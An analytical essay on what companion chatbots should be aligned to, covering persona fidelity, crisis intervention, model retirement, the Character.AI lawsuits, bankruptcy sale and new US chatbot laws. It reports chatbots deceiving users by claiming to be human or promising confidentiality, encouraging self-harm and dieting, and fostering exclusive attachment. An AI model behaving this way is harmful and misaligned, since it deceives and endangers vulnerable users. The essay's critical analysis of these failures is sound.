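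*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses a scoring guide that would reverse this verdict. The guide classes shaming a user and minimising their distress as harmful, and listening without judgement and referring them to help as protective. To care for Nadia, the chatbot must stop showing contempt, ask her plainly whether she is thinking of killing herself, tell her how to reach a crisis line and encourage her to contact someone she trusts.

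Lady Morwen could perhaps be kind in her own way by ordering Nadia to sit down and eat something. That might be the best answer to an ordinary bad day. In a crisis, though, Nadia needs to know that the concern is not part of the story.

It is hard to tell whether Nadia means herself, because the servant could also have said there was no point in going on. The exam suggests that she does, since it doesn't belong in a gothic mansion. But people put their own lives into fiction, and a chatbot that interrupted every sad scene would be useless for tragedy.

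The chatbot, or a program monitoring it, has to act on a probability. Let $p$ be the chance that the distress is real, $M$ the harm of missing it and $I$ the harm of interrupting for nothing. Interrupting is better when $pM > (1-p)I$, or

$$p > \frac{I}{I + M}$$

If missing a real crisis is 99 times as bad as a needless interruption, the chatbot should interrupt whenever $p$ is above 1%. Most interruptions near that threshold would be needless, so the chatbot should keep them brief. One sentence outside the story asking if she is all right would bother her little, but a page of warnings might drive her to an app that never checks.

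#### Kind characters were no safer

Liao and colleagues tested deployed chatbots in 960 simulated conversations, each 20 turns long, with people who were thinking about suicide or planning it. The table gives the share of conversations in which a model judge found at least five instances of harmful behaviour.

| Chatbot | Conversations with sustained harm |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
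| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The best friend character did about as badly as the bully, and the therapist did worse than either. A company therefore can't solve the problem by banning cruel characters. Grok wasn't playing a character, and its results were in the same range, so role-play is not the only cause.

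Recognising the crisis wasn't enough to prevent harm either. Grok fully recognised the danger in 85% of conversations and still caused sustained harm in nearly as many. A chatbot needs to know how to respond to a real crisis, as well as how to tell it from fiction.

These percentages are less certain than they look, because a language model played the users and one other model did all the judging. Six experts approved the definitions of harmful behaviour but did not check the judge's labels. But the differences between chatbots are so large that the ranking is probably about right.

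Real conversations show the same mixture of sympathy and harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots in its chat logs acknowledged the pain behind 66.2% of messages about suicide or self-harm, and encouraged or helped with self-harm after 9.9% of them.

### When the actor should step out

A good actor stops the play when someone in the front row collapses, and defenders of fidelity can say that a good chatbot would stop too. Lady Morwen's cruelty was justified only because Nadia had asked for it as part of a story, so once Nadia stops telling the story, the chatbot has no reason to stay in character.

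This is a convincing answer for Nadia. It works less well for someone who is getting what he asked for and hasn't stopped the story, but who chose a contemptuous character because he believes he deserves contempt.

Some triggers are easy to define. A user should be able to pause the fiction with a button or an agreed word, and the chatbot should then answer plainly.

A chatbot should also break character when a user sincerely asks whether it is human. In November 2026, Phillips, writing in *The Ticker Tape*, asked characters on several apps this question. A Character.AI version of Oscar Wilde replied, "I am quite human, I assure you", and characters on Nastia and Kindroid also claimed to be human. Pi, a general companion, said it was an AI. Wilde's answer is true to the character, and harmless if the user is joking. But the consistency score that Luz de Araujo and colleagues use drops whenever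 a character admits to being a language model, so a company that trained on such a score would train its characters to deny it.

A chatbot should break character most readily when a user shows signs of suicide, especially if they mention a method or a time. The character can't be relied on to notice these signs. When Liao and colleagues' simulated users moved from suicidal thoughts to a plan, the share of conversations in which Character.AI characters fully recognised the danger fell from 62–88% to 17–28%. A separate program that reads the conversation without playing a part would probably do better.

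The hardest trigger to spot is a pattern, because no single message is alarming when someone comes back every night for a month to be insulted. The chatbot could pick a quiet moment to step out of the story and ask whether they still want this character and how they feel after these conversations.

All of these triggers except the pause button depend on someone's judgment of what is good for the user. Persona fidelity lets a company avoid making that judgment while the story is going well, but not when the user is in danger.

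### The same character on a new model

A chatbot can stay in character all evening and seem like somebody else the next day because the company has replaced the model. In the formula, the description $p$ and the history $h$ are the same, but the model $f_\theta$ is new.

A company can test whether a new model stays in character by giving the old and new models the same description, history and messages. It can then ask long-term users whether they recognise the character in each model's replies, without telling them which model is which.

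The protests over GPT-4o show how much the actor can matter. OpenAI made it the default model in ChatGPT in May 2024 and replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, removing most people's access. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from those days, including one that read, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." In about 27% of the posts, users expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and in 13% they described depending on it for work or other practical purposes.

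From September 2025, ChatGPT could also switch to another model in the middle of an emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had picked. This is one way of breaking character, and it makes sense if the other model handles distress better. But the app should tell the user about the switch, or the chatbot they see as a friend will seem to have turned cold for no reason.

On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates the demand, because OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back only for paying users. OpenAI also said GPT-4o's admirers had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but it retired GPT-5.1 less than a month after GPT-4o. In November, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported similar complaints about the loss of another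 model.

Users called GPT-4o's successors cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of the models, disputes this. Even if the newer models are just as empathetic, a person can still miss the way GPT-4o talked.

#### What users are owed

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) examined 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that made a specific demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to account for its decisions, for instance by explaining major changes, and 42% wanted access to the model. Another 12% asked for a fairer transition, and only 1% for compensation. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, so they show what committed protesters wanted but are weak evidence about ordinary users.

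Permanent access is probably too much to ask. Anthropic says the cost of running old models grows roughly in proportion to how many there are, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*. Anthropic made an exception for the popular Claude Opus 3 but didn't promise the same for later models.

A cheaper step is to keep the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom quotes Anthropic's promise to do this for every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The company could then bring a model back, though nobody can talk to it while it is only a stored file.

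In October 2026, a #keep4o campaigner asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights so people could run the model themselves, as 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reports. Publishing them would give users the most freedom, but OpenAI could no longer correct the model or step in when a conversation became dangerous.

A company that offers persona fidelity should at least let users export the character description, stored memories and conversations in a form that another service can read. It should also keep the old version available for a while, as in Replika's case, though here the purpose is to let users adjust the description until the new model sounds right. Two weeks is very little time for that after a relationship of a year or more.

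Users have a harder time moving a character's script to another app when someone else wrote it. Huxiu's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026) describes a graduate student in China who learned on 3 July that her AI boyfriend of two years would disappear on 15 July. The platform let people move selected conversations to another app, but she couldn't move any of hers because her boyfriend was a public character created by another user.

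## Character.AI, its young users and the courts

Character.AI's user-written characters brought the choice of an alignment target before American courts, after the death of a 14-year-old user.

### How the platform worked

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in 2021. Both had been engineers at Google, where they worked on LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation that Google chose not to release at the time. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit against the company and its founders, quotes Shazeer explaining in 2023 that large companies worry about launching "products that can say anything" and that a startup can "just move faster".

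Character.AI opened on the web in September 2022 and as a phone app in May 2023. To make a character, a user writes a name, a description and some example dialogue, and the model predicts what that character would say next. By August 2025 the platform had more than 100 million characters, including celebrities, historical figures and cartoon animals from programmes for small children. The app was free, with a $9.99 monthly subscription for extras such as a better memory.

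According to the complaint, more than 20 million people used Character.AI each month, and users spent more than 2 billion minutes a month talking to its chatbots. That averages about 100 minutes a month per person, or a little over three minutes a day, though the average is rough because the two figures come from different sources. It also can't be used to tell how long the heaviest users talked. If 1% of all users talked for three hours a day, they would account for about half of all the minutes.

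### What the company called success

The company and its leaders described success in terms of all four targets. In January 2023 Shazeer said that the product would be "super super helpful to people who are lonely or depressed", a promise about wellbeing. The company wrote on its help pages that characters were "good at pretending to be real", a claim close to persona fidelity. By early 2024 it was calling its safety policies a "north star" on its website and saying that the product should never give replies likely to harm anyone. In 2025 its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, spoke of "an engaging space that fosters creativity" in a safe environment.

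Shazeer also said that the most fun part was to "throw something out there and let people use it however they want". That may be the most accurate description of the early product, because whoever wrote a character chose what it should be aligned to.

Public statements are weak evidence of what a company measures, and Character.AI does not seem to have published anything like Xiaoice's figures for conversation length or Chai's retention tests. Kentucky alleges that Character.AI tracked usage by age group, including children under 13, and used session data to personalise the product and make money from it. The complaint Kentucky filed in January 2026 has several passages about usage blacked out. The state filed an unredacted version in October, but the news coverage of it concerns harmful conversations, not the company's internal targets.

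Character.AI's tool for parents reports a teenager's average daily time on the platform, their most-used characters and the time spent with each, so the company must record engagement in that much detail. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, an opinion piece by Jones (2026), cites a disclosure that the company also trains its models on users' conversations.

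Kentucky goes further and alleges that the company designed its characters to entice children "in a manner that prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing". That may be true, but records of how long people use the app would not prove it, since almost every app keeps them. The public evidence does not show whether Character.AI rewarded its models for long conversations or chose between versions of them by how long conversations lasted.

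#### Why age matters to the defence of fidelity

The case for persona fidelity depends on the user knowing that the character is fiction and wanting it to be convincing. That is a less safe assumption for children. The American Psychological Association warned in 2025 that adolescents are less likely than adults to question a bot's accuracy and intent, and may struggle to tell simulated empathy from real understanding. Until late 2025 Character.AI relied on whatever birth date a user typed in, so it often could not know whether the user was an adult or a child.

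### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders, Google and Google's parent, Alphabet, in a federal court in Florida on 22 October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide earlier that year at 14. Her claims included product liability, wrongful death and unfair trade practices, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a summary of the court records on an app maker's website.

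Garcia alleged that her son became withdrawn and had trouble at school within a month or two of starting to use the app. He paid for a subscription and had sexual conversations with chatbots playing characters from *Game of Thrones*, one of which urged him to be only with it. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without the character he had fallen in love with. When he told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts, it kept discussing them and stayed in character.

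Asking what change would have prevented each of these replies can help separate their causes. The sexual role-play seems to be mainly a case of a missing constraint, because a rule against sexual conversation with minors, together with a working age check, would have prevented it whatever the model was trained to maximise.

The demand for exclusive love is more ambiguous. A possessive lover in a violent drama might well make it, and so might a chatbot trained to bring users back. The company has not disclosed its training rewards, so the record doesn't show which explanation is right. The response to his suicidal thoughts looks more like role-play without a limit, because the chatbot stayed in character when it should have left the story. On the day Garcia sued, the company announced a pop-up with the number of a suicide helpline.

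He may have turned to the chatbot because he was already becoming depressed, so none of this establishes that it caused his death. At trial, a court would have had to weigh the two explanations, with access to his full chat history and the company's internal documents.

#### The order of 20 May 2025

The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case before trial. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether the law would then offer a remedy. Conway dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress and removed Alphabet from the case. She let everything else proceed, including the claims against Google, which had argued that it was only an investor and service provider. The founders could argue again later that a Florida court had no authority over them.

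The company's main defence was the First Amendment's protection of free speech. It compared the case to earlier suits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons & Dragons. "The medium makes no difference," its lawyer wrote, according to Courthouse News. Conway answered that the defendants had failed to explain why words strung together by a language model are speech, and she was "not prepared" to hold that they are "at this stage". But she also found that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, and her order left open whether the First Amendment protects chatbots' words.

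The other large dispute was whether an app is a product, since the rules on defective products developed around physical goods. Conway held that Character.AI is a product when a claim concerns defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Her examples included the alleged lack of age verification and of tools for reporting a character. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her reasoning that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

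The distinction between a defect and expression is close to the one between behavioural constraints and persona fidelity. A missing age check is a defect, whereas a character's contemptuous remark looks more like expression. A company would therefore take a larger legal risk by leaving out safeguards than by letting its characters be unpleasant. Training for engagement is harder to classify, because rewarding long conversations is a design choice, but users encounter its effects only as text.

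In its case page *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free-speech organisation FIRE criticises the order for giving the First Amendment only a "cursory analysis". It adds that defendants have no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggests that such early wins may give plaintiffs "false hope". Both criticisms are reasons not to rely too heavily on the order, which is one trial judge's preliminary view of untested allegations.

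#### Settlement and dismissal

On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court they had reached a settlement in principle. It was part of a global settlement with many families, which a California court approved in July. On 15 October the plaintiffs in Garcia's case dismissed it with prejudice, so they can't bring the same claims again. The terms are not on the public docket.

Three other family suits ended the same way that month. One concerned a 13-year-old girl in Colorado who died in 2023. According to a *60 Minutes* report that Kentucky cites, she mentioned her intention to kill herself 55 times in her chats, and the app never alerted her parents or sought help for her. If the report is right, this failure is easier to diagnose than anything in Garcia's case, because the lack of a procedure for responding to such warnings explains it without any theory about characters or engagement.

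Moen found that, as of 25 October 2026, no court had held any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. Because of the settlements, no court examined how Character.AI trained its models, so the public may never learn what the models were rewarded for.

### The Kentucky complaint

Kentucky sued Character.AI and its founders on 8 January 2026, the day after the settlement notice in Garcia's case. It was the first chatbot harm case brought by a state, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, said tens of thousands of people in the state were active on the platform, thousands of them under 18, according to the local radio station WKMS (2026).

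Kentucky's main claim is that the company misled consumers by calling its product safe, so the company's public promises are part of the evidence. A state can make this claim without proving that a chatbot caused a particular death. Kentucky is asking for penalties of up to $2,000 for each wilful violation and an order to change the product.

The unredacted complaint describes conversations from 2025, several of which Horwitz (2026) reported for Reuters. One chatbot insulted a user who was unhappy with their appearance and encouraged them to stop eating. Another encouraged self-harm in a user who was thinking about it. A third user wrote to the company's help centre in March 2025 to report that a chatbot had turned aggressive, mocked their mental health and told them to kill themselves. According to the complaint, the help centre sent an automated message promising to look into it.

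The complaint does not give the ages of all the users in these chats, though it alleges that some were children. Some users may have asked for a cruel character. The company has said it prioritises its users' safety, and Google has said it played no part in developing the product.

Engagement is the least convincing explanation for these replies. Telling users to go away and die is a poor way to keep them, although some people do stay to argue. Fidelity to character fits better if the characters were bullies, but that would not excuse the replies. A separate filter could block encouragement to self-harm from any character, and filters are best at catching short, explicit statements like these. The company had announced better detection of harmful messages five months before the user wrote to the help centre.

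In a case from November 2024, a reporter using an account that gave an age of 16 talked to one of several characters that promoted anorexia, many of which had tens of thousands of interactions. The chatbot encouraged dangerous dieting, presumably following its description. A warning appeared only after the harmful advice, and the conversation continued. The chatbot played its character faithfully, but the constraints were too weak, since nobody should have been able to publish that character.

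#### Who is the author of a character?

If a user created the harmful character, the company might say the user is responsible. A US law known as Section 230 generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Kentucky argues that the law doesn't apply, because the company's model wrote the replies and the company controls the model's training and filters.

This seems mostly right as a description of how the system works. The user writes a few hundred words of description, and the model writes everything the character says. But the company is more clearly responsible for some replies than for others. If a character called "Bully" is rude, its author asked for that, but if it encourages a child to self-harm, the company could have stopped it regardless of what the author wanted.

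### Characters posing as therapists

Many characters present themselves as psychologists, therapists or doctors. Two consumer groups, the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, tested one of these characters. Jones reports that it promised the tester that anything they shared "stays just between you and me".

The promise was false, since the company stores conversations and trains its models on them, but a real therapist would have said the same thing. A therapist character that warned users about data collection would be more honest but less convincing. This is one of the clearest failures of fidelity as a target, because a better performance misleads users more. The promise may also have encouraged people to confide more and stay longer, but there is no evidence that the company trained characters to make it.

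In December 2024 the company strengthened its disclaimers on these characters instead of banning them. It told users not to rely on the characters for professional advice. This notice contradicts the personal assurance of a character that sounds caring, and a distressed teenager will probably give more weight to the assurance.

Banning the word "therapist" would not be enough either, since the platform's "Best Friend" character did nearly as badly in Liao and colleagues' tests. A more useful rule would forbid every character, whatever its name, from claiming professional qualifications or promising confidentiality.

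### Characters claiming to be human

Oscar Wilde was one of at least two Character.AI characters that claimed to be human in November 2026. On 2 November Phillips asked another character, apparently a time traveller, whether she was human. The character laughed, said "Yes, I am", and asked why Phillips wanted to know. Every chat on the platform was supposed to carry a notice that the character is not a real person.

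A chatbot on the app Nomi replied that it definitely thought it was human. On Nastia, one character said it was "fully flesh and blood" and another said it was not quite human and had no body. These opposite answers suggest that Nastia had no firm rule on whether characters could claim to be human, and that the answers came from the characters' descriptions or from chance.

Fidelity to the character is therefore the most likely cause on Character.AI too. A time traveller in a novel would say that she is human. She would also ask why someone wanted to know, so although the question at the end invites another message, it is not good evidence that the model was trained for engagement.

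These are the chats of one law professor, who is unlikely to be deceived. The risk is greater for a 13-year-old who has talked to the same character every night for months.

### What the company changed

Character.AI introduced its safeguards in stages, mostly while it was facing lawsuits. The complaint describes them, along with their weaknesses as Kentucky sees them.

| Announced | Change | Known weakness |
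|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A helpline pop-up when a user types certain phrases; models less likely to give minors suggestive content; a notice after an hour's session | Testers for *60 Minutes* clicked past the help message and kept chatting |
| December 2024 | Minors can use only characters that staff have reviewed, and can't publish their own; clearer disclaimers | Kentucky cites harmful chats from 2025 |
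| March 2025 | A weekly report for parents on time spent and favourite characters | It leaves out what the characters said, and a child could stop it by changing an email address |
| October 2025 | No open-ended chat for under-18s from late November; age checks | Users can give a false age, and Kentucky alleges that ways around the checks are widely known |

Of these measures, only the change to the minors' models was aimed at how the chatbot talks. The others restrict who can talk to it, give warnings or inform parents. They could reduce harm, but a company could adopt all of them and still train its models to maximise the time adults spend in the app.

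The parental reports also measure the wrong thing for this purpose, because an hour a day with one character might be a harmless adventure story or a conversation about suicide. Parents need to know about the second, but showing them every message would take away a teenager's privacy, and some teenagers have good reasons to keep what they confide from their parents. Alerting parents only to signs of danger would probably be a better compromise, though it would need an exception for children who are in danger from their parents.

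#### The end of open-ended chat for minors

The November 2025 ban was the most drastic step. The company gave under-18s less than four weeks' notice and limited their time on the app in the meantime. After the ban, they could still make videos and "Stories", in which they choose a scenario and watch characters act it out. Kentucky objects that some of these stories were romantic or violent.

A large advantage of a ban is that it doesn't depend on a filter recognising every dangerous conversation. But it also takes the chatbot away from teenagers who were using it well, such as a shy 16-year-old practising how to talk to classmates. It may also have distressed the most attached teenagers, as Replika's sudden change distressed adults. Doe (2025), a mother who testified to the US Senate, said that a chatbot had told her son that killing his parents would be an understandable response to their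 limits on his screen time. Taking a companion away from a child in that state needs care, and it is unclear how much help the company offered beyond its gradual limits.

#### Is there evidence that the safeguards worked?

For *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) tried in October 2026 to reproduce the behaviour described in Kentucky's complaint and could not. This is mildly encouraging, but a reporter's short test can easily miss behaviour that occurs in one conversation in a thousand. With 20 million users, behaviour that rare would still affect a great many people.

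Liao and colleagues' 2026 results suggest the opposite, but the study did not test the same characters before and after the safeguards, so it can't show whether the characters improved.

The ban made a better study possible. In late November 2025, users who had just turned 18 kept open-ended chat, while users a few months younger lost it. The two groups should otherwise have been very similar. A researcher could have surveyed both groups a few months later about loneliness, sleep and time with friends, and compared the answers. False birth dates would have reduced the difference between the groups but not eliminated it. The company had the necessary data, and the result would have helped every other company considering a ban, but it does not seem to have published such a study.

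### Bankruptcy and the sale

On 12 October 2026, Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It hoped to find a buyer who would keep the platform running, and said it would close the platform if it could not.

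For users, a closure would have meant losing their companions, though the company told them that they could export their data.

State governments had different concerns about the sale, and on 14 October a coalition of 40 attorneys general filed a notice with the court. One of them, the Illinois Attorney General, explains in *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) that the restrictions on minors are voluntary and incomplete, and that a future owner could reverse them. The states also objected to transferring users' private conversations about their mental health and relationships. Rijo reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) that the draft sale contract contained none of the nine conditions the states had asked for.

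Disney bid first, offering $20 million for a permanent licence to some of Character.AI's technology and for certain legal claims. A year earlier, it had demanded that Character.AI remove Disney characters, alleging that some of the chatbots were sexually exploitative. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company that was one day old, made the opening bid for the app itself. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the judge made Character.AI reveal that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was behind the company. The attorneys general count more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors.

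Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), values the bid at more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Adult users are to keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. The buyer will not receive minors' accounts or the associated data, and it says it is committed to the platform's existing safety standards.

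Leaving minors' accounts out of the sale answers part of the states' concern about privacy. It doesn't cover children who gave a false age, and the models may already have been trained on children's conversations. In November the states asked the court to also exclude models trained on certain sensitive data. The Federal Trade Commission has set precedents for this by making companies destroy models built on improperly collected data. But without the models, a buyer could offer little of the service that users want to keep.

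It also does nothing to preserve the safeguards. A 15-year-old whose old account is gone can open a new one in January, and only the new owner's policy will determine what the app offers her. A firm that has just paid $32 million for a chatbot platform will want more users, and an obvious way to get them would be to let teenagers chat freely again. The buyer may keep its word, and lawsuits like Kentucky's give it a reason to. But a condition in the court's sale order, or a statute that binds every owner, would be more dependable than a commitment in a press release.

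The judge has not yet approved the sale. The hearing is due on 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete the sale around the end of the month.

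## Rules of conduct in place of a measure of success

A law can bind whoever buys a chatbot platform, but nobody knows how to write one that requires good conversation. Listing what a chatbot may not do is much easier, and some people think such a list is enough. On this view, neither a company nor a government should specify what a good conversation is. The chatbot follows rules of conduct, and within them the user decides what to talk about, for how long and why.

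Most lists of conduct rules for social chatbots are similar. The chatbot should make clear that it is an AI, and should not claim human feelings or professional credentials. If a user mentions suicide, it should tell them how to get help. It should let users leave and take breaks, and should not encourage them to withdraw from other people. It should avoid sexual content with minors.

### Why rules might be enough

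Rules of conduct require agreement only about plainly bad cases. People disagree about whether an evening with a chatbot is well spent, but hardly anyone would defend a chatbot that encourages a child to keep self-harm secret.

Rules are also easier to check than the other targets. Anyone who reads a transcript can see whether the chatbot claimed to be human, while a user's loneliness after six months depends on many things that never appear there. A court can therefore enforce a rule, but it could hardly enforce a promise to make people happier.

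Rules also leave users a lot of freedom. Under the same few rules, one person can practise Spanish, another can write a tragedy, and a third can have a romance their friends would find ridiculous. A company that aims at wellbeing has to decide whether the romance is good for the user.

### The first laws in New York and California

New York passed its first companion law in May 2025. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), an archived copy of the text, defines an AI companion as a system that remembers its users, asks them unprompted questions about their emotions and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. The operator must have a way to detect suicidal users and refer them to crisis services, and must tell users that they are not talking to a human at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and every three hours after that. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business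 Law Section 1702* (2025) gives the starting date as 5 November 2025.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), usually called SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Like New York's law, it requires a crisis protocol, but a company has to disclose that its chatbot is an AI only if a reasonable person could be misled. If the company knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must always disclose that it is an AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and avoid producing sexually explicit images or telling the user to engage in sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000, whereas New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general.

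According to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), a summary for lawmakers, SB 243 is meant to address "emotional manipulation risks", but the final law does little about them. An early draft would have required companies to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, and from encouraging people to use the app more. It would also have required outside audits. Legislators removed both provisions, so California's law, like New York's, mainly requires warnings and emergency procedures.

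### The stricter rules for minors

New York's second law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists twelve features that companies may not offer to users under 18, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. It covers almost any generative AI that people can hold a continuing conversation with, so it very probably applies to ChatGPT too. A company must follow the rules for every user in the state unless it has checked that the user is an adult, and the user's word alone is not enough.

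California's second law, Adam's Law, is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents blame ChatGPT. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text, most of which applies from 1 July 2027. Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported the law.

| Rule | New York, since Nov 2025 | California, since Jan 2026 | New York, from Jan 2027 (minors) | California, from July 2027 (minors) |
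|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose being an AI | Daily and every three hours | If users could be misled; always for known minors | May not suggest it is human, even as a fictional character | Regular notices; may not claim to be human |
| Claim no feelings | No rule | No rule | Yes | Yes |
| Claim no professional role | No rule | No rule | May not imply a professional relationship | May not diagnose or treat, unless regulated as a medical device |
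| Respond to a crisis | Refer to crisis services | Refer to crisis services | May not promote self-harm | Refer to crisis services; if danger is imminent, alert a parent or connect to a helpline |
| Let users leave | No rule | No rule | May not make emotional appeals | May not discourage breaks |
| Do not isolate users | No rule | No rule | May not encourage isolation or secrecy | May not discourage telling a suitable adult about health or safety concerns |
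| Allow breaks | No rule | Reminder every three hours for known minors | No rule | One hour per session and two per day, unless a parent changes it |
| No sexual content with minors | No rule | No explicit images or direct encouragement | Yes | Yes, and no romance |

The new New York law leaves chatbots little room to stay in character with minors. A chatbot may not suggest that it is a fictional human, so a 16-year-old apparently couldn't use one to rehearse an argument with a rude boss or to interview Hamlet.

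New York also bars the chatbot from using personal or health information that a minor gave it in an earlier session or more than twelve hours ago. This would make it harder for a companion to exploit a child's confidences, but the rule has no exception for safety. If a girl writes on Monday that she wants to die and on Tuesday that she is giving away her guitar, the chatbot apparently isn't allowed to connect the two messages. California's default settings also turn off memory between conversations, but they exempt information needed to keep the child safe, which seems better.

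The problem in California is timing. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special rules for known minors. California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, but the replacement rules start in July. Unless another provision fills the gap, for the first six months of 2027 companies in California will have no duty under either law to remind children to take breaks or to keep sexual content from them. The disclosure and crisis protocol rules for all users will still apply.

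### Outputs, design and a duty of care

Most of these rules govern what a chatbot writes. Even New York's rule on engagement forbids only outputs that optimise engagement at the expense of the chatbot's safety guardrails, so a company that keeps its guardrails can still train for long conversations.

Other rules restrict the product's design. California's time limits and its ban on push notifications by default work regardless of what the chatbot has learned to write. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* explains that Oregon and Washington will also restrict how chatbots engage minors from 1 January 2027. Oregon mainly targets rewards that prolong use. Washington's law covers more, including excessive praise, imitation of romance, discouraging breaks and asking for gifts. An earlier version of Washington's bill, *ESHB 2225*, targets techniques that make a chatbot "engage in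 or prolong an emotional relationship".

Legislators have found it easier to agree on emergencies than on manipulation. In Nebraska, for example, a bill against extreme harms passed but one against manipulative features failed, according to Public Citizen's tracker of state bills, *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*. In *Chatbot laws*, Eichen and Leong (2026) count 11 states with such laws by June 2026. At least four of the nine besides New York and California had laws that do not take effect until 2027, according to WashU Law.

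A duty of care is broader than a list of rules because it requires a company to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, including harm that no rule covers. None of the laws in New York or California imposes a general duty of care. Adam's Law comes closest. It requires a company to assess the risks to children before it releases or substantially changes a chatbot, and to reasonably mitigate those it finds. The risks include severe psychological harm, so a company that finds its companion makes children dependent may have to act even if every reply follows the rules.

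Independent audits are meant to check this, starting by 2029, but companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. The exemption probably covers most dedicated companion apps, including Character.AI, for which the winning bid was a small fraction of that sum. It may reflect lobbying. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, one industry group complained that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on startups.

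For social chatbots, the European Union's AI Act mostly regulates disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to ensure that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act also bans manipulative techniques, but only those that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. China's ban on services that induce emotional dependence, in force since July, goes furthest. It regulates the effect on the user, which a company can't check by reading a transcript.

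### What developers ask of their own models

Developers' own rules also cover adults. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec on real-world ties. Under this section, its models should support a person's connections with the wider world, even if the person sees the model as a companion, and should avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude relies more on judgement. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude for the reasons they return to a good friend, not out of compulsion. Claude may offer emotional support, but it should also care whether the person has other people to turn to. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection.

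OpenAI's section is close to a rule of conduct, while Anthropic's approach includes a view of what makes someone good company. That view makes Anthropic's approach more useful in cases that no rule covers, but harder to check. A transcript doesn't show what the user would endorse on reflection, so Anthropic would need something like the follow-up questions that Anderson and colleagues propose.

These documents describe what the companies want, and no regulator enforces them directly. They may still have some legal force, since Kentucky's case against Character.AI is based mainly on the company's public promises about safety. Somebody has to test the models to find out whether they follow such rules.

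### EUDAIMONIA

EUDAIMONIA, a benchmark by Huang and colleagues, is one of the most thorough tests of this kind. They first wrote a code of conduct with help from more than 30 psychologists, safety staff at AI companies, and lawyers involved in cases about harm to young users.

The code has three principles. A chatbot should be open about not being human, so it shouldn't imitate human hesitation, refer to humans as "we" or leave a user thinking it is a person. It should protect relationships between people, so it shouldn't invent a life story, claim emotions, flatter users, defer to them when they are wrong or offer itself as a substitute for human company. It also shouldn't use hooks that keep a conversation going longer than the user wants. An informed adult can override these defaults, for example by asking for role-play.

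#### How the test works

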